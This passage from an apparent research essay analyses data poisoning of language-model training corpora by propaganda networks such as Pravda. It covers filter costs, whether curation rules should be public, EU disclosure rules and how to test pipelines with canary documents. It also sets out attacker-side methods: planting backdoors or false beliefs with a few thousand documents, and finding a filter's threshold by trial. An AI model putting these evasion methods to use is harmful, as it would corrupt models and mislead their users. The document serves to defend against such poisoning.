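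Staff costs are modest if the automated steps have already shortened the list. Assuming a reviewer costs $100,000 a year, it would cost about $58,000 to review the 6,762 news stories that unreliable sites dominated in Hanley and colleagues' data, and about $75,000 to review the 9,000 or so sites that two detectors both flagged in the earlier example. A list of confirmed networks remains useful for later corpora and for other developers. Seeders get a similar benefit, because a page that stays online can enter successive corpora for free until somebody adds it to such a list.

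How much good text a filter removes depends on how precisely it identifies its target. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, removing every document with two or more of the listed terms would have taken out 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Adding the classifier as a lenient second stage reduced this to 0.94%. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter weakened the model mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology, the legitimate subjects closest to the target. For a filter aimed at propaganda about Ukraine, the corresponding loss would be honest reporting about Ukraine.

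The computing time a defense takes matters less than the recent text it keeps out. The biology filter took a day and a half, but holding back text from unknown sites for a year would leave a model short of recent local news. A developer could shorten the wait for sites in languages where a person can read a good sample of the text.

### Does the seeder always have the advantage?

People who think seeders have the cost advantage can point to the price list, where 2,000 documents cost $3,300. They can also cite Souly and colleagues, who found that planting a backdoor took the same 250 documents however large the corpus was. If planting a belief works the same way, the seeder's cost stays fixed as corpora grow, while the defender has more text to check.

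Growth could even make seeding cheaper, because a developer who needs more text may keep a larger share of the web, which raises p. Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to outperform filtered text only with enormous amounts of computing, so for now most developers have good reason to filter. The text Mohri and colleagues studied also dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI-generated writing. They expect the AI-generated share to grow, which may weaken the case for keeping everything.

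However, seeders have to pay for a campaign before they know p. DFRLab concludes that the success of these campaigns varies a great deal, "often by chance". For example, its tests found no trace in Llama of Doppelgänger's pages or Glassbridge's own articles. If p is a tenth of what a seeder expected, the seeder gets a tenth as many documents into the training data as planned, and may never find out.

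The order of events also helps the defender. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker chooses the text before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. Anyone building a corpus from the same crawls as Dolma 3, for example, could have used VIGINUM's findings about the Pravda network. Only developers who check for poisoning gain this advantage, and one who learns of a campaign after training has to keep the finished model or pay to train a new one.

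Later training also helps the defender somewhat. Instruction tuning removed most of the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models. Relying on this would be unwise, because *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a single run in which a backdoor's success rate rose from 0.2% after pretraining to 20–24% after later stages of training. O'Brien and colleagues add that people can undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of further training. A planted preference that tuning has suppressed might return the same way, though nobody in these studies tested that.

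Removing the text before training is more durable, at least for knowledge. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the unwanted material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering works better as models get larger. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical text filtered out did about as well in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute.

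O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents. When earlier researchers filtered out toxic text, their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should work against a story about an invented laboratory in Armenia and less well against a general sympathy for the Kremlin, which a model could pick up from many kinds of text.

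The seeder probably has the advantage against developers who never look for campaigns, and on obscure subjects where a few thousand documents would outnumber everything else. On widely covered subjects, a developer who limits how much text it takes from each operator and uses published investigations is in a much stronger position.

The most useful number to measure is k for beliefs. Researchers could train models of several sizes on corpora that vary both how often the same false claim appears and how much honest text covers the subject. If k grows with the amount of honest text, seeders will struggle on any well-covered topic, but if it stays fixed, they will gain as corpora grow.

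The assumed 0.6% would be much easier to replace with a measurement. Common Crawl already holds about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English-language site, and researchers could run them through Dolma 3's public tools and count how many survive. Dividing the number of captured pages by the number in the site's sitemap would give the share of the site that the crawler captured. Leaked budgets like the Social Design Agency's might help estimate c, if somebody separates what the contractor spent from what it told its customers.

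We don't know how much honest text a defender removes with each tenfold cut in p. Researchers could measure this by applying the same filter to Pravda's pages and to honest news sites of the same age and language.

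## Whether curation rules should be public or secret

Outsiders can run that comparison on Dolma 3 because the Allen Institute has published its filters, but not on the pipelines behind ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. Seeders can also test a page against Dolma 3's filters before publishing it, but they have to guess at OpenAI's.

A developer can disclose some parts of a pipeline and keep others secret. Each part gives something to seeders and something to honest researchers:

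| What the developer publishes | What a seeder learns | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | Which archives and sites are worth aiming at | Whether a given site could have reached the model |
| Method, described in words | Which kinds of evidence count | Whether the method suits its purpose |
| Code | Bugs to exploit | Bugs to report |
| Trained classifiers | How a draft would score | Whose pages score badly |
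| Thresholds | How high a score has to be | How many pages each group loses |
| Blocklist | Which sites to abandon | Which honest sites are on it by mistake |
| Final corpus | Which pages got in | Whether it contains campaigns nobody had noticed |

How much a blocklist gives away depends on where its entries came from. Pravda's operator can already learn from VIGINUM's report that investigators knew about 193 of its sites, so a curator who blocks those sites gives nothing away by saying so. If a curator discovered a network independently, publishing its name would warn an operator who thinks nobody has noticed.

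### The case for secrecy

Secrecy helps only if seeders would otherwise exploit the published rules, and they easily could. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run the public filtering tools, and they note that the Olmo, DataComp-LM and FineWeb projects have also revealed their exact data sources.

Whether testing a draft improves its chances of passing curation is less certain. Graf and colleagues write that the extent of this advantage "remains to be analyzed". Testing hardly helped their own comments, and pages with planted comments passed less often than pages with ordinary ones (5.5% against 7.2%). Pravda's operator could rewrite whole pages until they passed, which should help much more, but nobody has measured this.

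Secrecy also works only if seeders have no other way to learn the rules. Private developers probably use many of the same techniques as the open projects, so a page tuned to pass Dolma 3's quality classifier might also pass a private one. Researchers could get a rough idea of how often this would happen by tuning pages to pass Dolma 3's classifier and counting how many also pass DataComp-LM's.

### What secrecy costs

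Most of what researchers know about these defenses comes from open data and open tools. Lucy and colleagues could measure whose pages filters remove because they could run the filters themselves. DFRLab could count Pravda's pages because anyone can query Common Crawl and the company CheckFirst maintains a public dashboard of the network's articles. HalfLife depends on Dolma 3's public tools, and Graf and colleagues warn that other pipelines may give different inclusion probabilities. If a private pipeline handled comments just as badly, only its owner or a seeder who succeeded could find out.

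Secrecy also means that a large company's list of networks protects only its own models. Smaller developers and those who release their models' weights would benefit most from a shared blocklist. DFRLab expects them to have the most trouble, since they rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter those archives rigorously.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar argument in favor of public designs. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can study the standard cipher AES and look for flaws, while each user picks a secret key. A stolen key is much easier to replace than a leaked design.

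For a filter, the system would be the method, the code and the written rules. There are several candidates for the key.

A curator could choose at random which sites to review by hand. Suppose 100,000 sites supply enough text to matter, and reviewers read 1,000 of them, which takes one person about a month at ten minutes each. If a network has 150 of these sites, the chance that reviewers see at least one is

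1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78

and its operator can't reduce that chance by reading the method. The reviewers still have to recognise the site as part of a campaign and trace its sister sites. Discarding pages at random would not work as a defense, because honest publishers would lose as large a share of their text as the seeder.

The key could also be a hidden set of trusted sites. If a curator published TrustRank's 178 seeds, a seeder would know where to buy a link. Suppose the curator instead publishes a pool of 1,780 suitable sites and secretly draws 178 seeds from it. A link bought from a random site in the pool then has a one in ten chance of coming from a seed, so getting a link from a seed costs ten times as much on average. The real protection is weaker, because the other sites in the pool probably receive some trust through links and pass it on.

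Changing thresholds between corpora is the least effective secret a curator can keep, since a page that scores far above the threshold will still pass when the threshold moves. The page with Graf and colleagues' comment about gravity in Australia had a quality score of about 0.003, nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic. Raising that threshold tenfold would have kept the comment and removed legitimate pages that had barely passed.

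### Where the analogy with encryption fails

A wrong guess at an encryption key gives no hint of how close it was, and the shortest AES key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Seeders can find a filter's threshold by trial if they can see its verdicts. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. A seeder tries a page that scores 0.5, then one at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and halves the remaining range each time. Ten tests locate the threshold to within

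1/2^10 ≈ 0.001

Hiding the threshold doesn't help much if seeders can still find out which pages were accepted. They can test a page immediately against a published classifier and threshold, or check later whether it appears in a published corpus. With a closed developer, they can only examine the next model's answers, which are hard to trace back to particular pages. This lack of feedback probably protects the developer more than the secrecy of its classifier does.

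A cipher also keeps out everyone without the key, while a filter has to admit millions of publishers who have never heard of it. A seeder whose site and writing look like an honest publisher's will therefore get in even if the curator keeps the rules secret.

Curation rules work best when they rely on signals that stay expensive to fake even when publicly known. A cap on how much text is accepted from each operator, for example, still costs seeders money to get around after the developer announces it. But if a developer announces that its classifier favors helpful explanations, seeders can use any language model to write them.

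### The Google leak

In spring 2024, internal documentation for Google's search systems appeared in a public code repository, apparently by accident. The search marketers Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of it that May. The documents described more than 14,000 attributes that Google could store about pages, sites and links. They did not show how much each attribute counted in ranking, or which ones Google was using. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information.

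Marketers had already guessed several of these signals. They had long suspected that Google scored whole sites for authority, though its representatives denied it, and the leak contained an attribute called "siteAuthority". The documents also covered click data, which a Google executive had described in court the previous year. Despite years of secrecy, outsiders had therefore learned or guessed the main signals, though not the exact formula.

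The Google search leak is a poor test of how much damage disclosure does. Google overhauled its spam policies in the same few months, so nobody can separate the leak's effect on search results from the effect of the policy changes. The ranking weights also stayed secret. Spammers who learn that a site's age matters can't change the age of a new site, though they may be more inclined to buy old domains.

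The leak also shows that companies can lose secrets without an attack, and AI companies' suppliers have had the same problem. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked list from Surge AI, which supplies data for fine-tuning models. Surge took the document offline, and Anthropic said it did not know about the list. A curator who depends on a hidden list of trusted sites should be ready to replace it.

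### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, so the template requires much more information about where text came from than about how developers filtered it.

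On the form, developers list the top 10% of the domains they crawled themselves, ranked by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer and a small one each crawled ten million domains, the large one would have to name a million and the small one 1,000.

The longer list would probably expose a campaign like Pravda's. Going by Gao and colleagues' counts, a site that supplied a few hundred documents should easily make the top 10%. Seeders would also learn which of their sites got in, but not how much weight their text received.

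However, the domain list leaves out text from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl. Developers only have to name and link to each large collection and, if they used only part of one, describe in general terms how they chose that part. A developer could therefore train a model on the Pravda pages in Common Crawl without listing any Pravda domains in its summary.

The Commission deliberately let developers keep the precise details of curation and the exact mix of sources confidential. In one field, developers describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, for example with blocklists or classifiers, but the field does not cover data selection for other purposes, such as making a model more capable. Developers therefore don't have to mention a quality classifier, a reputation weight or a cap on a narrative. If they remove sanctioned outlets because EU law requires it, as TildeOpen's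 developers did, that might belong in this field.

The Commission also recommends that developers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used text from a domain that isn't on the list. A small newspaper could find out this way that its articles weren't used, but not whether a filter dropped them or the crawler never visited its site.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

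### What developers publish

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They scored the five documents they found out of 242 points, and the one for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest.

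Many more summaries have appeared since then. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which led the January study, gives the count for early August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and 46 models that lack one.

The summaries offer little help to anyone looking for a campaign. In August the lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl had not stated which version they used. Researchers therefore don't know which Common Crawl snapshots to search for Pravda's pages.

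The leading developers answer the question about domains by describing kinds of websites:

- OpenAI, in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals.
- Anthropic, in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites.
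- Google, for its Gemma 4 models, lists educational, government, legal and research sites.

They are just as general about filtering. OpenAI mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. Anthropic describes its removal of illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

OpenAI names one outside list that it uses to help decide which sites to exclude, the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for counterfeiting and piracy. Anyone can read that list and look for mistakes in it. Developers could cite VIGINUM's reports or the EU's sanctions lists in the same way without telling seeders anything new.

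The lab gives OpenAI's summary for Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 gets a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Open projects such as Apertus and the French company Pleias mostly get As. These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, so a project with an A may still have weak defenses against seeding.

California also has a training-data law, and the first disclosures under it were similarly broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares AI data disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have made too little use of research on what makes disclosure effective.

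### Between public and secret

A confidential audit would let outsiders find errors without revealing the rules to seeders. An auditor would inspect the filters, the blocklist and the removed pages, and publish only the error rates. The public might learn that a filter wrongly drops 2% of Latvian news sites, but not how it identifies suspicious sites. The auditor should choose which removed sites to check, since a developer could pick ones that make the filter look accurate. Companies already share confidential material with regulators. Blankvoort and colleagues note that companies meet most of their duties under the AI Act through unpublished documentation.

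Developers could also answer questions about groups of sites. A researcher might submit the addresses of 1,000 local newspapers and learn what share of them the developer had downweighted. A seeder could abuse this by submitting a list twice, replacing one newspaper with its own site the second time. If the share rises from 8% to 8.1%, the seeder knows that the developer has downweighted its site. Rounding the answers to the nearest 5% and accepting lists only from known researchers would make this much harder.

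A developer could also delay publication, releasing the rules for one corpus after it has built the next. This works well for anything the developer replaces each time, such as the random draw of sites to review or the hidden set of trusted sites, but poorly for a quality classifier that changes little between corpora, because a seeder who learns what passed last time can write more text like it.

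Outsiders would also need to know that the developer had not edited its blocklist before releasing it. When training starts, the developer could add a long random string to the list and publish a cryptographic hash of the result, a short code that changes if even one character is altered. When the developer later releases the list and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. Until then, the random string stops seeders from testing guesses about the list's contents against the hash.

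## Testing a pipeline with planted documents

A developer can test whether its blocklist stops anything by planting its own text and seeing how far it gets through the pipeline. Publishing a hash of the blocklist lets the developer prove later that it didn't edit the list, but doesn't show whether the list works. The planted text can be a canary document, a harmless test page with a unique marker that lets a tester search for the page in a corpus or check for traces of it in a finished model.

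### What people already plant

Other people plant markers in text too, for different purposes:

| Device | Who plants it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark canary string | People who write tests for AI models | To ask developers to leave out any document that contains it |
| Copyright trap | Authors and publishers | To find out whether a model trained on their work |
| Data watermark | Authors and publishers | The same, with a known rate of false alarms |
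| Crawler honeypot | Website owners | To identify crawlers and who uses what they collect |
| Canary document | Developers and auditors | To measure how much planted text gets through, and where the rest drops out |

Documents planted to test defenses against seeding need a marker that the pipeline's filters don't search for, since real campaigns don't label their pages with a known string. Benchmark canary strings are unsuitable because they work only if developers search for them and remove the pages that contain them.

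Mapmakers have long drawn fictitious streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* by inserting an invented passage many times into a book. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) made a randomly chosen change to a whole collection of documents before publication in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, either adding a random string to the end of each document or swapping letters for lookalike characters.

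Later designs are harder to spot or remove. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces words with rarer synonyms, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) uses slightly different versions of a trap instead of exact copies.

For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) bought 20 domains and filled them with pages about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks for details such as a home town, and the server filled them in differently for every visiting program. Two months later, the researchers asked roughly 20 chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that named a town shown only to Google's crawler had probably drawn on Google's copy of the page.

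Seiden and colleagues counted a crawler only if at least two of its details turned up, because one detail had about a one in 1,000 probability of matching by chance, compared with one in a million for two. They found that chatbots often relayed text that only search engines' crawlers had received. The method detects what chatbots retrieve while answering, so it can't show whether a page reached a training corpus.

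### Setting up the test

A developer could run a test with canary documents in five steps.

1. Write texts about invented things, such as a village bell-ringing club, so that no page makes a false claim about anyone real. Give each text a random code and an invented fact, for example that the club cast its bells from old tram rails. The code is easy to search for, but the fact is more likely to survive if the pipeline has a language model rewrite pages.
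2. Vary the kind of site, the wording, the language and the number of copies, and assign texts to these groups at random. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with no copies show what a tester would find by chance.
3. Record each text, its address, its group and the date it went online. Publishing a hash of this record, as with the blocklist, prevents anyone from later changing it to suit the result.
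4. Count the survivors in each group after the crawl, and again after text extraction, each filter, deduplication and mixing.
5. Test whether a model trained on the corpus has learned the markers.

Ordinary-looking markers cause false matches. Seiden and colleagues had to discard matches on numbers, because a chatbot that mentions its 2024 knowledge cutoff would match a page whose marker was 2024. They also discarded matches where the marker was part of a longer phrase, such as "Port" in "West Port".

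The fourth step needs a comparison group. Only about 1.2% of the documents that enter Dolma 3's pipeline reach the final mix, so a tester who sees 99% of the canaries disappear may have measured only ordinary filtering. A defense against campaigns should remove a larger share of the canaries written to look like a campaign than of ordinary pages on similar sites. Dolma 3's filters showed little of this selectivity when Graf and colleagues tested them on planted comments.

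### How many canaries to plant

If each canary independently has a probability p of reaching the corpus, the chance that at least one of n canaries gets in is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

At HalfLife's inclusion probability of 0.13%, the tester needs about 2,300 canaries. That probability is low partly because most pages have no comment section. A tester who posts only where comments are possible has an inclusion probability of about 4% per comment (0.719 × 0.055) and needs only about 75 canaries.

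One arrival shows that a route is open, but it gives a poor estimate of the inclusion probability. With 2,300 canaries, the tester should expect about three to arrive and could easily see one or six. To estimate the probability to within about a fifth of its value, the tester would need about 96 arrivals, or 74,000 canaries.

Comparing two filters also takes a lot of text. If a new filter halved the inclusion probability from 0.13% to 0.065%, the tester would need about 36,000 canaries for each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 47 would pass the old filter and 23 the new one. A simulation needs fewer canaries because the same pages can go through both filters.

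These calculations assume that each canary succeeds or fails independently, but pages on the same site do not. If all 2,300 were on one new site, and the crawler had a 50% chance of never finding it, the test would find no canaries at least half the time. The tester should therefore spread the canaries over many sites and count both the pages that reach the training data and the sites they came from.

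### Checking whether a model has seen a marker

A developer can search its own corpus for the markers, which is the most reliable check. Outsiders can usually test only the model. Developers may want to test the model too, because text can reach the corpus without leaving much trace in the weights.

The test uses the model's loss, a measure of how much a string surprises it. For a string of n tokens,

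loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token i | the tokens before it)

Suppose the marker is a string of characters drawn at random from a set of 100. A model that gives each character the same probability, 1/100, has a loss of ln(100), or about 4.6, per character. If the model has learned the string well enough to give each correct next character a probability of one half, its loss falls to about 0.7.

The fall in loss is usually much smaller than that, so the tester needs to know how much the loss varies by chance. Wei, Wang and Jia generate many more strings by the same random process, leave them unpublished, and compute the model's loss on each. The p-value is the share of these strings with a lower loss than the planted one. It estimates how often a model that had never seen the planted string would have a loss this low on it.

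They also report a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the planted string's loss and the average loss of the unpublished strings. Suppose the unpublished strings have an average loss of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A planted string with a loss of 4.2 has a Z-score of −4. If the strings were a quarter as long, their losses would vary about twice as much and the same difference would give a Z-score of only −2, so longer strings are easier to detect.

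A developer who checks many markers needs a stricter cutoff. About 2.3% of unseen strings fall below −2 by chance, so checking 1,000 markers would produce about 23 false alarms. A cutoff of −4 would almost certainly produce none.

The random draw makes this a fair test. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can reliably test whether a model was trained on an ordinary article. The tester would need to know how the model would behave if it had never seen the article, and can't retrain the model to find out. Comparing the article with newer ones doesn't help, since the model may predict those less accurately just because they describe new events.

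With a marker drawn at random from a known set, the tester can rank every string in the set by the model's loss. If the marker comes among the k least surprising, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k / (number of strings in the set)

So a marker that ranks first among 1,000 candidates has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being a coincidence.

### How often the loss test works

A marker usually has to appear many times in the training data before it can be detected. Wei, Wang and Jia tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model whose training text is mostly public. They looked for hashes posted on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, since hashes look almost like random strings. One long hash that occurred 12 times had a Z-score of about −10, but shorter ones needed more than 100 occurrences. They estimate that detection becomes reliable after about 90 occurrences.

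Meeus and colleagues got weaker results with CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They compared planted traps with similar passages they had kept out of training. The table gives the chance that their best method scored a planted trap as more familiar than an unplanted one, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
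|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on roughly a ninth as many tokens, which probably explains much of the difference. In small experiments, Wei, Wang and Jia found that a watermark became harder to detect as the training data grew, but stayed strong if the model grew too. *Hubble* supports the finding about training data, since its models of 1 and 8 billion parameters memorized inserted text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

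A model that shows no sign of a marker may still have trained on it. A developer could improve its chances of detecting the marker by also testing versions of the model saved during training. Repeating the marker across documents helps the loss test, but deduplication is designed to remove repeated text. However, an 80-character code at the end of otherwise different pages is far shorter than the 500-byte minimum for removal in Dolma 3's last deduplication pass.

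Another approach combines weak evidence from many documents. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) makes several rewordings of each text, each with its own statistical watermark, and uses a paired test to compare the model's responses to them. The test gave significant results for benchmarks that made up less than 0.001% of the training data, even though each question appeared only once. This method would suit canaries that have to read like normal prose.

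*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports detection rates of 33% to 78% for five kinds of marker. These rates come from a simulator with assumed distributions rather than a real model, so they are weak evidence about what a tester would find.

The loss test also requires a model's token probabilities, which many chatbots don't reveal. Wei, Wang and Jia left open whether their watermarks survive instruction tuning.

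### Live planting or simulation

A tester can put canaries on the real web, or insert them into archived pages and run the pages through a copy of the pipeline. Graf and colleagues chose the second method to avoid affecting real websites.

| What the tester wants to know | Simulation | Live planting |
|---|---|---|
| Will a crawler find the page, or return to it? | No | Yes |
| Will moderators or spam filters remove the text? | No | Yes |
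| Which curation filters does it pass? | Yes | Yes, if the developer keeps records of each stage |
| Will other sites copy it? | No | Yes |
| How does the pipeline treat real propaganda? | Yes | No, because the tester would have to spread it |

Simulation is the better choice for most questions about filters. A tester can plant 72,000 canaries in a copy of the corpus without adding a page to the web, and can use archived Pravda articles, which are more realistic than a story about bell-ringers. The developer can then delete the copy, so none of this text reaches a model that people use.

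Live planting is worth the effort for questions about crawling, but it is slow. Seiden and colleagues submitted their sites to three search engines, linked to them from other websites, and then waited two months.

Website owners should agree before a tester uses their sites. Posting thousands of unrequested comments would be spam, even if they were harmless, and volunteers would have to clean it up. The tester could instead ask a few hundred bloggers whether they would accept an occasional test comment over the next six months, without saying which comments are tests. But bloggers who know about the test might moderate more carefully than usual.

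Testers can't get permission from every developer who will crawl the pages. In a crawl of 250 billion documents, 2,300 canaries are about one page in 110 million, which is little cause for concern. In a language with only 100,000 documents, they would be more than 2% of the text, and models might learn quite a lot of their invented content. For such languages, testers should simulate the planting instead of publishing the canaries.

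After the test, the developer can take the pages down and publish the markers, which others can use like benchmark canary strings to filter out archived copies.

### Has any developer done this?

Developers report tests with planted text, but the ones described here bypass the crawler and the web filters. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), model-development reports include canary-based memorization tests. In a standard test of this kind, an auditor inserts invented secrets directly into the training data and tries to extract them from the model. The CroissantLLM team likewise let Meeus and colleagues insert their traps into books before training.

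Meeus and colleagues also put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the software behind Common Crawl's crawler, collected it, but they did not follow the page any further. None of these studies traced a page from the live web through a developer's curation filters into a model. Developers may have done so privately and would have some reason not to publish the results, because seeders could use them to learn which routes are open.

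### What a pass proves

Developers who run the test repeatedly may end up with filters tuned to the canaries. If every canary describes a village club and ends with a code, a classifier trained on them can learn to look for clubs and codes. Seiden and colleagues wrote their page templates by hand so that signs of machine-written text wouldn't affect their results, and that precaution makes sense here too.

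It is safer to hide half of the canaries from the people who adjust the filters, and to write new ones for each corpus. If a filter catches 95% of the canaries its designers have seen and 30% of the others, the 30% figure better predicts how it would perform against a campaign.

Even if the test is run honestly, passing it supports only a narrow claim. If a developer plants 2,300 canaries on new websites and none reaches the corpus, the inclusion probability for that kind of page is probably below 0.13%. At that rate, up to about 4,700 of the 3.6 million articles that the Pravda network published in 2024 could still get in. *Believe It or Not* planted a false fact with as few as 2,000 documents. To bring that upper limit on admitted articles below 2,000, the developer would need to plant about 5,400 canaries and find none in the corpus.

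That limit applies only to pages like the canaries, on similar sites and in the same language. It doesn't cover a paid article in a newspaper, an edit to Wikipedia or a story that somebody rewords a hundred times. A failure is easier to interpret. If the bell-ringing club turns up in the final mix, the developer knows that a new website can get text into the corpus, and can use the counts from each stage to see which filters let it through.
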